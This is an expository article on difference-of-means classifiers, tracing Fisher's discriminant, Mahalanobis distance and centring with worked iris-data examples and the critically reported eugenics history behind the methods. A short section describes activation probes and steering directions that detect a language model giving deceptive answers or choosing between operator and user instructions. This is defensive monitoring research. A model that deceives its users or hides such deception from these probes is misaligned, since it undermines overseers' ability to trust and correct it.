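# Difference-of-means classifiers, from Fisher's discriminant to probes of neural networks

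## Class means and the nearest-mean rule

A difference-of-means classifier is a statistical method for deciding which of two classes a new case belongs to. It averages the known examples of each class, takes the line from one average to the other as its direction, and scores a new case by its position along that line. The method belongs to discriminant analysis, the branch of statistics for assigning cases to known groups. In a landmark paper of that branch, *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, Fisher (1936) looked for the weighted sum of four flower measurements that best separates one species of iris from another. Researchers now apply closely related arithmetic to the internal states of language models, where the two classes may be honest and deceptive answers.

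Language model researchers call the difference between the two averages difference-in-means, DiffMean or mass-mean direction, among other names. Many of their methods also subtract a shared average from every case. Whether this changes anything depends on how the researcher uses the result, for reasons that a short derivation and some school geometry can explain.

### Vectors, means and spread

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. The length and width of a flower's sepals and petals make a vector of four numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with four axes. Shimodaira and Tang (2026), in *Classification 1 and 2*, turn a picture of a digit into a point in 64 dimensions by listing the brightness of its 64 cells. *Introduction to Information Retrieval* represents a document with one number for each word in the vocabulary. The number is high when the word is frequent in that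 document and rare in the collection as a whole. A language model's internal state already consists of lists of numbers, so it needs no conversion.

The class mean, or centroid, is the average of all the vectors in one class, computed position by position. Mardia (2023), in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, gives the class means for the iris data that Fisher published, which has fifty flowers of each species. The means for setosa and versicolor follow, in centimetres, along with the two quantities the classifier needs.

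| | Sepal length | Sepal width | Petal length | Petal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of setosa | 5.006 | 3.428 | 1.462 | 0.246 |
| Mean of versicolor | 5.936 | 2.770 | 4.260 | 1.326 |
| Mean difference (versicolor minus setosa) | 0.930 | −0.658 | 2.798 | 1.080 |
| Midpoint | 5.471 | 3.099 | 2.861 | 0.786 |

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. If only the petal measurements are used, the mean difference is (2.798, 1.080), and its dot product with a flower whose petals are 3.0 cm long and 1.0 cm wide is 2.798 × 3.0 + 1.080 × 1.0 = 9.474. A vector that matters only for where it points is called a direction. The dot product of a case with a direction measures how far along that direction the case lies, in units that depend on the length of the direction vector. A linear classifier computes one dot product and compares it with a threshold,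 the score at which the verdict changes from one class to the other.

A class mean gives the center of a class but not how widely its members scatter. Variance measures the scatter of one number as the average squared deviation from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Covariance measures whether two numbers deviate together. Suppose a class has four flowers whose petal lengths and widths are (3, 1), (4, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 2) cm. Their mean is (4, 1.5). The lengths deviate from it by −1, 0, 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 0.5, and the widths by −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives 0.25. The covariance is the average product of each flower's two deviations, (0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.25. It is positive because longer petals tend to be wider. The covariance matrix is a square table with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. When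 the deviations are measured from each example's own class mean, as here, the matrix is called the within-class covariance.

### Choosing the nearer mean

The simplest way to use two class means is to assign a new case to the class whose mean is closer. Calafiore and Fracastoro (2019), in *Sparse ℓ1 and ℓ2 Center Classifiers*, note that this nearest-centroid rule is still widely used because it needs little computation. Training takes one pass over the data, and each new example updates the stored mean without revisiting the old ones. The rule is a linear classifier whose direction is the difference between the two means.

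Write m₀ and m₁ for the two class means and x for the new case. The squared distance from x to a mean is the dot product of x − m with itself, so

‖x − m₀‖² = x·x − 2x·m₀ + m₀·m₀

‖x − m₁‖² = x·x − 2x·m₁ + m₁·m₁

Subtract the second line from the first. The term x·x, the only one in which x multiplies itself, appears in both lines and drops out:

‖x − m₀‖² − ‖x − m₁‖² = 2x·(m₁ − m₀) − (m₁·m₁ − m₀·m₀)

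The last bracket factors like any difference of squares, into (m₁ − m₀)·(m₁ + m₀). With c for the midpoint (m₀ + m₁)/2, that is 2(m₁ − m₀)·c, and so

‖x − m₀‖² − ‖x − m₁‖² = 2(m₁ − m₀)·(x − c)

The left side is positive exactly when x is closer to m₁, and the right side is positive exactly when x has a larger dot product with the mean difference than the midpoint c does. Choosing the nearer mean is therefore equivalent to scoring x by its dot product with the mean difference and using the midpoint's score as the threshold.

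We can check the equation with the flower from before. Its squared distance to the setosa mean is 1.538² + 0.754² = 2.934, and to the versicolor mean 1.260² + 0.326² = 1.694. The difference is 1.240. For the other side of the equation, the flower differs from the midpoint by (0.139, 0.214), and twice the dot product of that with (2.798, 1.080) is also 1.240. The flower's score is 9.474, and the midpoint's is 8.854. Comparing distances and comparing scores both assign the flower to versicolor, by a narrow margin.

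The result depends on using squared distance. Calafiore and Fracastoro also study a version that sums absolute differences and uses medians as class centres. In that version the terms in x do not cancel, so the rule is not linear. They also point out that a measurement with the same mean in both classes has no effect on the decision, because its weight is zero. In the iris table, petal length has the largest entry in the mean difference, so it gets the most weight. Sepal width has a negative entry because versicolor has the narrower sepals.

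### When no other rule makes fewer errors

Choosing the class with the nearer mean is the best possible rule when both classes follow a normal distribution (the bell curve, extended to many dimensions), have the same spherical spread, and are equally frequent. Spherical means that the standard deviation, σ, is the same in every direction and all covariances are zero, so each class forms a round cloud.

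When the classes are equally frequent, picking the class under which a case like x is more probable makes the fewest errors. In a round normal cloud, that probability depends only on the distance from the centre and falls as the distance grows. If the two clouds have the same size, the more probable class is therefore the one with the nearer mean. Shimodaira and Tang reach the same rule by writing out the normal density and cancelling the terms that both classes share. The bell shape matters less than the roundness, since any density that falls with distance in the same way for both classes would lead to the same rule.

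Under the three conditions, the error rate is Φ(−D/(2σ)), where D is the distance between the means, σ is the standard deviation of each class along the line joining them, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Along that line, each class is a bell curve, and the threshold is D/2 from each mean. A case is misclassified if it falls more than D/2 from its own class's mean toward the other, which is D/(2σ) standard deviations. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2023) proves the more general case in which the two classes share a covariance matrix of any shape, and the spherical formula follows from it.

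For the petals of setosa and versicolor, D is 3.0 cm. With an invented spread of σ = 1 cm, the error rate would be Φ(−1.5), or 6.7%, about one flower in fifteen. The rate depends only on the ratio of D to σ, so halving σ would reduce it to Φ(−3), or about one flower in 740. These figures also assume that the means are exact. In practice, a researcher estimates them from limited examples, which makes the classifier somewhat less accurate.

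Chan (2020), in *Lecture 09 Bayesian Decision*, works out the case where one class is more common than the other and both have equal spherical spread. The direction is still the mean difference, but the threshold moves from the midpoint toward the mean of the rarer class by (σ²/D) × ln(p₁/p₀), where p₁ and p₀ are the frequencies of the common and the rare class. Suppose versicolor is nine times as common as setosa, with D = 3 cm and σ = 1 cm as before. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.197, so the threshold moves by 0.73 cm and ends up 0.77 cm from the setosa mean instead of 1.5 cm. The overall error rate falls from 6.7% to 3.4%, but the error rate for setosa rises to about 22%, while that for versicolor falls to 1.3%.

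The two class means determine the direction. The right threshold also depends on how often each class occurs, which can change between settings while the means stay the same.

Mardia tested the iris data for normality, one of these conditions, using one statistic for lopsidedness and another for the weight of the tails. Neither statistic differed significantly from what a normal distribution would give for any of the three species. With fifty flowers per species, such tests can miss a mild departure from normality, and they don't test whether the clouds are round.

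### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, typically of thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each of which adds something to them, and the model predicts the next token from the output of the last layer. An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer for a given input. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect whether a concept is present. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, build such probes for the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception, they show the model the same unfinished true statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and record the activations on the words of the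 statement. One of their probes is the mean of the deceptive activations minus the mean of the honest ones. The statement is identical in both versions, so whatever it contributes equally to both cancels in the subtraction. The same direction can also be used for steering, which means adding it to the activations while the model runs to change the output. Bajwa and Poesio scale each direction so that adding one unit of it moves the average activation without the behaviour to the average activation with it.

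The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose three deceptive answers score 5, 3 and 2, and two honest answers score 4 and 1. The deceptive answer scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. AUROC uses no threshold, and adding 100 to all five scores would not change it. Bajwa and Poesio prefer it to accuracy because accuracy requires a threshold, and one that suits one kind of probe or one dataset may not suit another.

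*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses almost the same rule that was used to classify flowers to study whether a model's activations reveal that its answer to a problem is correct. Its direction is the mean activation over passing attempts minus the mean over failing ones. It computes AUROC by comparing only attempts at the same problem, so a probe cannot raise its score by recognising which problems are easy.

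*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares the mean difference with logistic regression on medical questions phrased in several styles. Logistic regression is a standard method that finds its direction by adjusting the weights to fit the labels. The two probes performed similarly in most styles. In the "note" style, the mean difference did better in all four models, by 0.070 on average, or about seven more correctly ranked pairs in every hundred.

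### The shape of the spread

The nearest-mean rule uses only the two class means, so it treats every class as if it were a round cloud. Real measurements seldom form round clouds, partly because the shape of a cloud depends on the choice of units. A flower with petals 2.7 cm long and 1.0 cm wide lies nearer to the setosa mean. If the widths are recorded in millimetres and the lengths in centimetres, the same flower lies nearer to the versicolor mean, because differences in width now count a hundred times as much in the squared distance.

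The nearest-mean rule can do badly when some measurements vary much more than others within each class, even if the class means are far apart. Suppose two equally frequent normal classes have means that differ by 2 on each of two uncorrelated measurements. Within each class, the first measurement has a standard deviation of 4 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.5. Because the means differ equally on both measurements, the rule gives them the same weight, and the noise in the first obscures the class difference in the second. The rule misclassifies 31% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a rule that uses only the second measurement.

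Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a language model. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, they gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions, one from the system's operator and one from the user, and tried to predict from its activations which it would follow. The mean difference with its threshold at the midpoint reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares correct in each class) of 0.81 at its best layer. Weighting the mean difference by the within-class covariance raised the best figure to 0.97, though at a different layer. A classifier given only labels for the type of conflict and the style and placement of the instructions scored 0.80, almost the same as the plain mean difference.

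## Fisher's discriminant: weighting the mean difference by the spread within classes

Fisher's discriminant, also known as linear discriminant analysis or LDA, is the weighting that raised the best balanced accuracy to 0.97. It multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance, so the direction depends on the spread within the classes as well as on their means. Fisher published it in the paper on irises, which appeared in the *Annals of Eugenics* in 1936. The statistics behind it came from attempts to measure how much two groups of human skulls differed.

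### Measuring the distance between groups

In the 1920s the statistician Karl Pearson ran a laboratory at University College London that compared skulls in order to classify human races and trace their migrations. He held the Galton Chair of Eugenics (Gower 2008, *The biological stimulus to multidimensional data analysis*). Eugenics was the movement to "improve" human populations by controlling who had children. The archive that now hosts the *Annals* carries a warning that prejudice against racial, ethnic and disabled groups often pervaded eugenicists' work.

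Pearson (1926), in *On the coefficient of racial likeness*, set out the laboratory's measure of how much two groups differ:

coefficient = (1/p) × Σ [N₁N₂/(N₁ + N₂)] × (dᵢ/sᵢ)² − 1

Here p is the number of measurements, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of skulls in the two samples, dᵢ is the difference between the sample averages on measurement i, sᵢ is the standard deviation of that measurement, and Σ is the sum over all the measurements. Pearson subtracted 1 because, if both samples come from the same population, each term in the sum is about 1 on average by chance.

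The coefficient grows with the size of the samples. Suppose two populations differ by half a standard deviation on every measurement. The coefficient is then 2.5 on average with 20 skulls from each population, and 25 with 200 from each. According to *The Lives and Afterlives of Skulls* (Clever, 2020), Pearson's group graded its results on a scale from 1 to 31 and took a higher value to mean that two races had separated earlier. Fisher objected in an article for anthropologists that a high value showed only that the samples were larger than necessary to prove a difference.

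The formula also ignores correlation, which is the covariance of two measurements divided by the product of their standard deviations. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the measurements do not vary together. Pearson's group assumed that correlations between skull measurements were low, and Pearson noted that a test that allowed for them "would involve prohibitive labor". The laboratory wanted 30 to 40 measurements per skull, and someone would have had to calculate the 780 correlations among 40 measurements by hand.

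The researchers chose the groups before they did any arithmetic, so a better formula would not have removed the prejudice from the project. Clever describes Frank Cleaver's 1937 study of jawbones, in which six of 136 comparisons showed no significant difference. Cleaver blamed the method because he expected those samples to represent quite distinct races.

### Allowing for correlation

Prasanta Mahalanobis, an Indian statistician who worked in Pearson's laboratory in 1927, wanted a distance that would not grow with the sample. Pearson rejected the proposal, and Mahalanobis went on developing it in India, where he had already studied what he called race mixture in Bengal. The version in Mahalanobis (1936), in *On the Generalised Distance in Statistics*, takes correlation into account. Statisticians now call it the Mahalanobis distance and usually write its square as

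Δ² = d·S⁻¹d

where d is the mean difference and S is the within-class covariance matrix. To multiply a matrix by a vector, take the dot product of each row of the matrix with the vector, which gives a new vector. The inverse S⁻¹ is the matrix that undoes multiplication by S. With only one measurement, S is just the variance, and Δ is the distance between the means in standard deviations.

For two measurements with a variance of 1 and a correlation of r, the formula becomes

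Δ² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁d₂)/(1 − r²)

If the correlation within groups is 0.9 and one group's average is higher by 1 on both measurements, Δ² is 0.2/0.19, or 1.05. If that average is instead higher by 1 on one measurement and lower by 1 on the other, Δ² is 3.8/0.19, or 20. Pearson's coefficient would be the same in both cases. But members of a single group often differ by being larger on both measurements, and seldom by being larger on one and smaller on the other. A difference of the second kind between two groups is therefore much better evidence that they are distinct.

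McLachlan, in *Mahalanobis Distance*, explains the formula as a change of coordinates. Multiplying by S⁻¹ has the same effect as replacing the original measurements with uncorrelated ones of variance 1, which makes each class a round cloud, and then taking the ordinary distance between the means.

Harold Hotelling, an American statistician, arrived at almost the same expression from a different question. A t-test checks whether a difference between two averages is larger than chance would explain, for one measurement at a time. Hotelling (1931), in *The Generalization of Student's Ratio*, extended the test to many measurements at once. In the notation used here, his statistic is

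T² = [N₁N₂/(N₁ + N₂)] × d·S⁻¹d

with d and S estimated from the samples. T² does grow with the sample, as it should, because more data make a given difference harder to put down to chance. Hotelling (1936) stressed that the result is the same after any linear change of the measurements, such as a switch from centimetres to millimetres.

Fisher (1938), in *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements*, put the three lines of work into one notation and explained how their aims differed. Hotelling tested whether two groups differ, and Mahalanobis estimated how far apart they are. Both obtained a single number, which does not give the direction in which the groups differ. Fisher's discriminant gives that direction, which can then be used to score a new case.

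### Deriving the weights

Fisher had suggested the idea to others before he applied it to irises. In 1935 Mildred Barnard used it to find the weighted sum of measurements that showed the clearest trend over time in four series of Egyptian skulls. For the irises, Fisher looked for the weighted sum of the four measurements that makes the difference between two species' averages largest relative to the standard deviation within species.

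Let w be the list of weights. The score of a flower x is w·x, so the average scores of the two species differ by w·d. The variance of the score within a species is w·Sw. For two measurements that is

w₁²s₁₁ + 2w₁w₂s₁₂ + w₂²s₂₂

where s₁₁ and s₂₂ are the variances and s₁₂ is the covariance. The task is to choose w so as to maximise

(w·d)² / (w·Sw)

At the maximum, a tiny change in any one weight leaves the ratio as it is. Increase the weight wᵢ by a tiny amount ε. The numerator grows by the fraction 2ε·dᵢ/(w·d), and the denominator grows by the fraction 2ε·(Sw)ᵢ/(w·Sw), where (Sw)ᵢ is the i-th entry of Sw. The ratio stays level only if these two fractions are equal, so

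(Sw)ᵢ = dᵢ × (w·Sw)/(w·d)

The last factor is the same for every measurement. It affects the length of w but not its direction, so we can set it to 1. That leaves Sw = d, and therefore

w = S⁻¹d

McLachlan's change of coordinates shows why this is the maximum. In the new coordinates the clouds are round, so the standard deviation is the same in every direction and the ratio is largest along the line that joins the two means. Fisher's discriminant is that line, converted back to the original measurements. The largest value of the ratio is d·S⁻¹d, the square of the Mahalanobis distance.

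Fisher's rule is therefore the nearest-mean rule applied after transforming the data to make the clouds round. If the two classes are normal, equally frequent and share the covariance matrix S, the rule's error rate is Φ(−Δ/2). McLachlan gives 30.9% for Δ = 1 and 15.9% for Δ = 2.

Fisher's rule fixes both failures of the nearest-mean rule from the last section. In the example with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5, the noisier measurement gets one sixty-fourth of the weight of the other, and the error rate falls from 31% to 2.2%. The classification of the flower with petals 2.7 cm long and 1.0 cm wide no longer depends on the units. Fisher's weights for petal length and width are in the ratio 1 to 0.90. The flower is 0.161 cm below the midpoint in length and 0.214 cm above it in width, so its score relative to the midpoint is −0.161 + 0.90 × 0.214, or about +0.03, and the rule narrowly classifies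 it as a versicolor. Measuring width in millimetres makes the deviation ten times as large and the weight one tenth as large, so their product stays the same.

### The weights for the irises

For each measurement, the table shows the mean difference between versicolor and setosa, the standard deviation within species, and the weight that Fisher obtained. The scale of the weights is arbitrary, and Fisher later rescaled them to give sepal length a weight of 1.

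| | Sepal length | Sepal width | Petal length | Petal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (cm) | 0.930 | −0.658 | 2.798 | 1.080 |
| Standard deviation within species (cm) | 0.442 | 0.348 | 0.354 | 0.158 |
| Fisher's weight | −0.031 | −0.184 | 0.222 | 0.315 |

Petal width has the largest weight, although the species differ much more in petal length. The standard deviation of petal width is less than half that of petal length, so a one-centimetre difference in width is stronger evidence of species than the same difference in length.

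The weight of sepal length is negative, even though versicolor has the longer sepals. Within a species, flowers with longer petals also tend to have longer sepals, with a correlation of 0.64. Versicolor has much longer petals than setosa, so one would expect it to have longer sepals too. Based on all three other measurements, the pattern within species predicts sepals 1.19 cm longer than setosa's, but the actual difference is 0.93 cm. Versicolor's sepals are therefore short relative to its other measurements, so among flowers that agree on those measurements, a longer sepal is slight evidence for setosa.

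By the same reasoning, each measurement's weight in Fisher's discriminant depends on the part of its mean difference that the other measurements do not predict, divided by the part of its variance that they do not predict. We can tell whether a class is high or low on a measurement from that measurement's entry in the plain mean difference, but not from its weight alone.

For these two species, the weighting makes little practical difference. Their averages are 7.8 within-species standard deviations apart along the plain mean difference and 10.2 apart along Fisher's direction. If the scores are normally distributed, the plain mean difference misclassifies about one flower in 20,000, and Fisher's direction misclassifies fewer than one in a million. Both rules classify all one hundred flowers correctly. *The 'iris' data*, an essay on the history of the dataset, calls it a bad example for modern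 machine learning because the groups are so distinct and the measurements so few. The essay also points out that botanists did not need such a rule, since other features distinguish the species in the field and the flowers shrivel when dried.

The two directions are nevertheless clearly different. Fisher devised a test of whether a proposed set of weights could be the best one for the populations sampled. For the irises, the test rejects at the 1% level any weights whose scores have a within-species correlation below 0.9976 with the scores from the fitted weights. The correlation for the plain mean difference is 0.77, so fifty flowers of each species are more than enough to establish that it is not the best direction, even though it makes no errors on them.

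### A measurement with no mean difference

An example with two measurements illustrates the benefit of the weighting. Suppose two equally frequent normal classes have means (0, 0) and (1, 0), and within each class both measurements have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The second measurement has the same mean in both classes, so it cannot separate them on its own, and the nearest-mean rule does not use it. That rule compares the first measurement with 0.5 and misclassifies 30.9% of cases.

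The covariance matrix and its inverse are

S = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1]  and  S⁻¹ = (1/0.19) × [1, −0.9; −0.9, 1]

with a semicolon between the rows. Multiplying S⁻¹ by the mean difference (1, 0) gives weights proportional to (1, −0.9). The new score is the first measurement minus 0.9 times the second. The average scores of the classes are still 0 and 1, but the variance of the score is only

1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

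The standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.436. The threshold is now 0.5/0.436 = 1.147 standard deviations from each mean, and the error rate is Φ(−1.147), or 12.6%.

The second measurement helps because it predicts most of the noise in the first. Suppose the two values are 0.9 and 1.0. The nearest-mean rule chooses the second class because the first value is close to that class's average. But the second value is one standard deviation above average, and since the two measurements rise and fall together, the first is probably high for the same reason. The corrected score is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1.0 = 0, which is the average for the first class, so Fisher's rule chooses that class.

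A measurement with a large mean difference can help much less. Change the second mean to (1, 1), so that the classes differ by a full standard deviation on each measurement. Then S⁻¹d is proportional to (1, 1), the same direction as the mean difference, and the error rate is 30.4%. Adding the second measurement reduces the error rate by only half a percentage point, because it mostly repeats the first. Even when measurements are correlated, Fisher's direction coincides with the mean difference whenever the mean difference lies along one of the axes of the elliptical cloud, as it does here. In a round cloud every direction is such an axis, so the two rules are always the same.

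The improvement from 30.9% to 12.6% depends on knowing the correlation. If the measurements are uncorrelated, subtracting 0.9 times the second only adds noise, and the weights (1, −0.9) misclassify 35.5% of cases, more than the nearest-mean rule's 30.9%. A researcher has to estimate every entry of S from the examples, and when there are more measurements than examples, the estimated matrix has no inverse.

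### The same direction from regression

Regression predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of measurements, choosing the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. A classification problem has no natural quantity to predict, but the researcher can create one by assigning a number to each class. Fisher assigned N₂/(N₁ + N₂) to each of the N₁ members of one class and −N₁/(N₁ + N₂) to each of the N₂ members of the other. These values differ by 1 and sum to zero over all the examples. He then proved that the regression weights point in the same direction as the discriminant.

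Write b for the regression weights, d for the mean of the first class minus that of the second, and k for N₁N₂/(N₁ + N₂). The weights that minimise the squared errors satisfy

Ab = kd

where A records how all the examples scatter around the average of the two classes together. That scatter has two parts. One is the scatter of the examples around their own class means, which is nS, with n = N₁ + N₂ − 2. The other exists because the class means themselves differ. Its entry for measurements i and j is k·dᵢdⱼ, and multiplying it by b gives k(d·b)d. The equation becomes

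nSb + k(d·b)d = kd

Move the second term to the right:

nSb = k(1 − d·b)d

The factor k(1 − d·b) is a single number, so Sb is a multiple of d, and b is a multiple of S⁻¹d. The difference between the class means adds to the total scatter only along d, so it can change the length of the regression weights but not their direction.

We can check this with the correlation of 0.9 and means of (0, 0) and (1, 0). If the classes are large and equal in size, the difference between the means adds 0.25 to the first variance. Dividing the equation by the number of examples then gives the total covariance, [1.25, 0.9; 0.9, 1], on the left side and (0.25, 0) on the right. The solution is b = (0.568, −0.511), and its second weight is −0.9 times the first, as before.

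Any program for ordinary regression can therefore find Fisher's direction, though the proof does not determine the threshold. Fisher also pointed out that regression normally takes the measurements as given and treats the predicted quantity as random, whereas here the class numbers are fixed and the measurements are random. The standard significance test is still valid, because Hotelling had already derived the distribution of T² for this situation. T² can be computed from R², the share of the variance in the class numbers that the regression explains, as T² = nR²/(1 − R²). For setosa and versicolor, R² is 0.963.

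### The same direction from probabilities

The ratio Fisher maximised and the regression require no assumption about the shape of the classes, but neither proves that the rule makes the fewest possible errors. B. L. Welch derived that result in 1939 by comparing how probable a case is under each class, the same argument that justifies the nearest-mean rule for round clouds.

For normal classes with the same covariance matrix S, the logarithm of the probability density at x is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance from x to the class mean. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is therefore

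½(x − m₀)·S⁻¹(x − m₀) − ½(x − m₁)·S⁻¹(x − m₁)

The algebra is the same as for the nearest-mean rule. The term x·S⁻¹x appears in both halves and cancels, and what remains is

(m₁ − m₀)·S⁻¹(x − c)

where c is again the midpoint between the means. This is Fisher's score minus the score of the midpoint. Unequal class frequencies again shift only the threshold.

The cancellation requires that both classes have the same covariance matrix. When they do not, the quadratic terms in x remain and the boundary is curved. Mardia describes the case of a single measurement, where the best rule assigns both ends of the scale to the class with the larger spread and an interval in between to the other class. Suppose one class has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and an equally frequent one has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The best rule assigns values between 0.51 and 3.99 to the second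 class and all others to the first, which no rule with a single threshold can do. It assigns a value of 10 to the first class, even though 10 is closer to the mean of the second.

The iris data meet Welch's condition of normality better than his condition of a shared covariance. Mardia found no clear departure from normality in tests, but notes that the species' covariances look different in plots. On a score that Fisher constructed to compare all three species, the standard deviation was 2.4 for setosa, 4.2 for versicolor and 4.3 for the third species, virginica. The error rates calculated above assume a shared covariance, so they are only approximate.

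### More than two groups

C. R. Rao, who worked with Mahalanobis in Calcutta, extended the method to several groups in 1948. Each class k gets its own score,

mₖ·S⁻¹x − ½ mₖ·S⁻¹mₖ + ln pₖ

where mₖ is its mean and pₖ its frequency, and a new case goes to the class with the highest score. Subtracting one class's score from another's gives the two-class rule for that pair. The boundary between any two classes is therefore straight, and the direction that separates them is S⁻¹ times the difference between their means.

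With three or more groups, a researcher may also want a few directions that show the differences among all of them at once. Gower credits Rao with this method, called canonical variate analysis. It looks for the weights a that maximise

(a·Ba) / (a·Wa)

where W records the scatter of the examples around their own class means and B records the scatter of the class means around the grand mean, the average over all the classes together. With two groups, B contains only the mean difference, and the answer is Fisher's discriminant. With three groups, the means lie in a plane, so two directions are enough to describe every difference between them, however many measurements there are. Fisher's paper of 1938 had already separated the comparisons among groups from the component that belongs to the grand mean.

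Mardia applied the method to all 150 irises. Using only the first direction and choosing the species with the nearest average score, he misclassified two flowers, both versicolors classified as virginicas. A rule based on the normal likelihoods, with all four measurements, misclassified three. Using the two sepal measurements alone led to 30 errors. Mardia tested the rules on the same flowers he had used to calculate the weights, so they would probably make somewhat more errors on new flowers.

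Fisher compared the three species to test whether versicolor was a hybrid of the other two, as Edgar Anderson, the botanist who collected the data, suspected. If so, versicolor should differ twice as much from setosa as from virginica, because virginica has about twice as many chromosomes as setosa. The measurements could not settle this when taken separately. Versicolor's sepals, for instance, are narrower on average than those of either supposed parent.

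Fisher therefore combined the measurements into a single score, with weights chosen to separate three species whose means are spaced in the ratio 2 to 1. In Mardia's figures, the average scores are −10.8 for setosa, 22.9 for versicolor and 38.2 for virginica. Versicolor is thus 33.7 from setosa and 15.3 from virginica, a ratio of 2.2 to 1. This differs from 2 to 1 by about 1.4 standard errors, too little to reject the hypothesis. *The 'iris' data* reports that later genetic evidence confirmed that versicolor descends from ancestors of the other two species.

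Few researchers could use these methods at the time, because inverting a matrix by hand took so long. Gower joined the Rothamsted agricultural station in England in 1955, shortly after it installed a computer with a memory of fewer than 2,000 words. His colleagues were already using it for a canonical variate analysis of teeth, hoping to distinguish populations of fossil and modern apes.

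## Subtracting the grand mean: what it removes and what it leaves unchanged

Canonical variate analysis measures each class from the grand mean. Researchers who study language models also often subtract a grand mean from vectors before comparing them or building directions from them. Subtracting a mean from every vector is called centring. Centring on the grand mean completely changes the results of some calculations and has no effect on others.

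### The argument for centring

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) centre the activations of Gemma 3, a model that takes both text and images. They treat the activation for a word such as "Jupiter" as the sum of a component common to all words and a component specific to that word. They estimate the common component by averaging the activations for 100 assorted words, then subtract it. They note that the common component would otherwise dominate the cosine similarities between activations.

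For classes with many examples, the model needs a third term for noise:

x = h + fₖ + e

Here h is the part that all vectors share, fₖ is the part specific to class k, and e is the noise, which varies between examples and averages to zero. Averaging the examples of a class removes most of the noise. If the noise is independent across examples, averaging 100 of them reduces its standard deviation to a tenth. The class mean is then close to h + fₖ, and subtracting the grand mean removes h.

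Subtracting the grand mean leaves fₖ minus the average of all the class parts, because the grand mean contains both h and that average. We cannot separate h from this average using data, since adding a vector to h and subtracting it from every fₖ would produce the same x. Centring on the grand mean adopts the convention that whatever the classes have in common on average counts as shared.

The argument therefore depends on three premises. The shared part must be the same in every class and combine with the rest by addition. The classes must match in everything except the property of interest. The researcher must not need anything that all the classes have in common. The interpretation of a centred vector depends on these premises, but the algebra of centring holds for any vectors.

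### Two classes

With two classes, taking the difference of the class means removes the shared part, h, without subtracting a grand mean: (h + f₁) − (h + f₀) = f₁ − f₀.

Centring the class means first makes no difference to the direction. If a fraction p₁ of the examples belongs to the first class, the grand mean is g = p₁m₁ + (1 − p₁)m₀, and

m₁ − g = (1 − p₁)(m₁ − m₀)

The centred class mean is the mean difference multiplied by a positive number. For the petals of setosa and versicolor, which have fifty flowers each, the grand mean is the midpoint (2.861, 0.786). Versicolor's mean minus the grand mean is (1.399, 0.540), half of the mean difference (2.798, 1.080). A probe ranks cases the same way with either vector, but in steering the length of the added vector matters. With balanced classes, adding the centred class mean moves the activations half as far as adding the mean difference.

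### Three or more classes

With K classes of equal size, write r for the average of the other K − 1 class means. Then Kg = mₖ + (K − 1)r, and rearranging gives

mₖ − g = ((K − 1)/K) × (mₖ − r)

A centred class mean is therefore the difference between that class's mean and the mean of all the other classes, scaled down slightly. When the classes are unequal in size, the scaling factor is 1 − pₖ, and r is the average over all the examples outside class k.

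Suppose three classes of equal size have the means (100, 3, 0), (100, 0, 3) and (100, −3, −3). Their grand mean is (100, 0, 0), and the centred means are (0, 3, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (0, −3, −3). The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For the first two class means, it is 10,000/10,009, or about 0.999, before centring and 0 afterwards. The value before centring is close to 1 because the first coordinate, which all the classes share, is much larger than the other two.

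Adding a fourth class of the same size, with mean (100, 12, 0), moves the grand mean to (100, 3, 0), which is also the mean of the first class. The first class's centred vector is now (0, 0, 0), which has no direction, and the second class's vector has turned by 45 degrees, from (0, 0, 3) to (0, −3, 3). The classes themselves have not changed, so the difference between their means is still (0, 3, −3). The nearest-mean rule can still identify the first class, because its mean is at least 4.2 units from every other. But the average of the other three means is also (100, 3, 0), so the contrast between the first class and the rest is zero. A centred class mean therefore depends on which other classes are included, and for some sets it is zero.

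Centring also constrains the cosines between class means. The centred means of equal-sized classes sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. This squared length equals the sum of the individual squared lengths plus the dot products of all pairs, so the dot products must be negative on average. Abrahao (2026) proves in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that if the centred means of K classes all have the same length, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1). That is −1 for two classes, −0.5 for three and about −0.01 for a hundred. Abrahao had earlier taken an average close to this value as evidence that language models arrange categories of words at equal angles, but now rejects that evidence because any centred vectors of equal length would produce it.

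The same caution applies to *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), which measured the average cosine between cluster centroids in a small language model as 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after it. The value before centring is evidence of a shared component, but the value after it is close to what the identity implies for any large set of centroids of similar length. Testing whether the centroids are evenly arranged would require looking at how much the individual cosines vary.

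### Decisions that centring cannot change

Subtract any vector v from every class mean and from the new case. The differences that the nearest-mean rule uses do not change:

(x − v) − (mₖ − v) = x − mₖ

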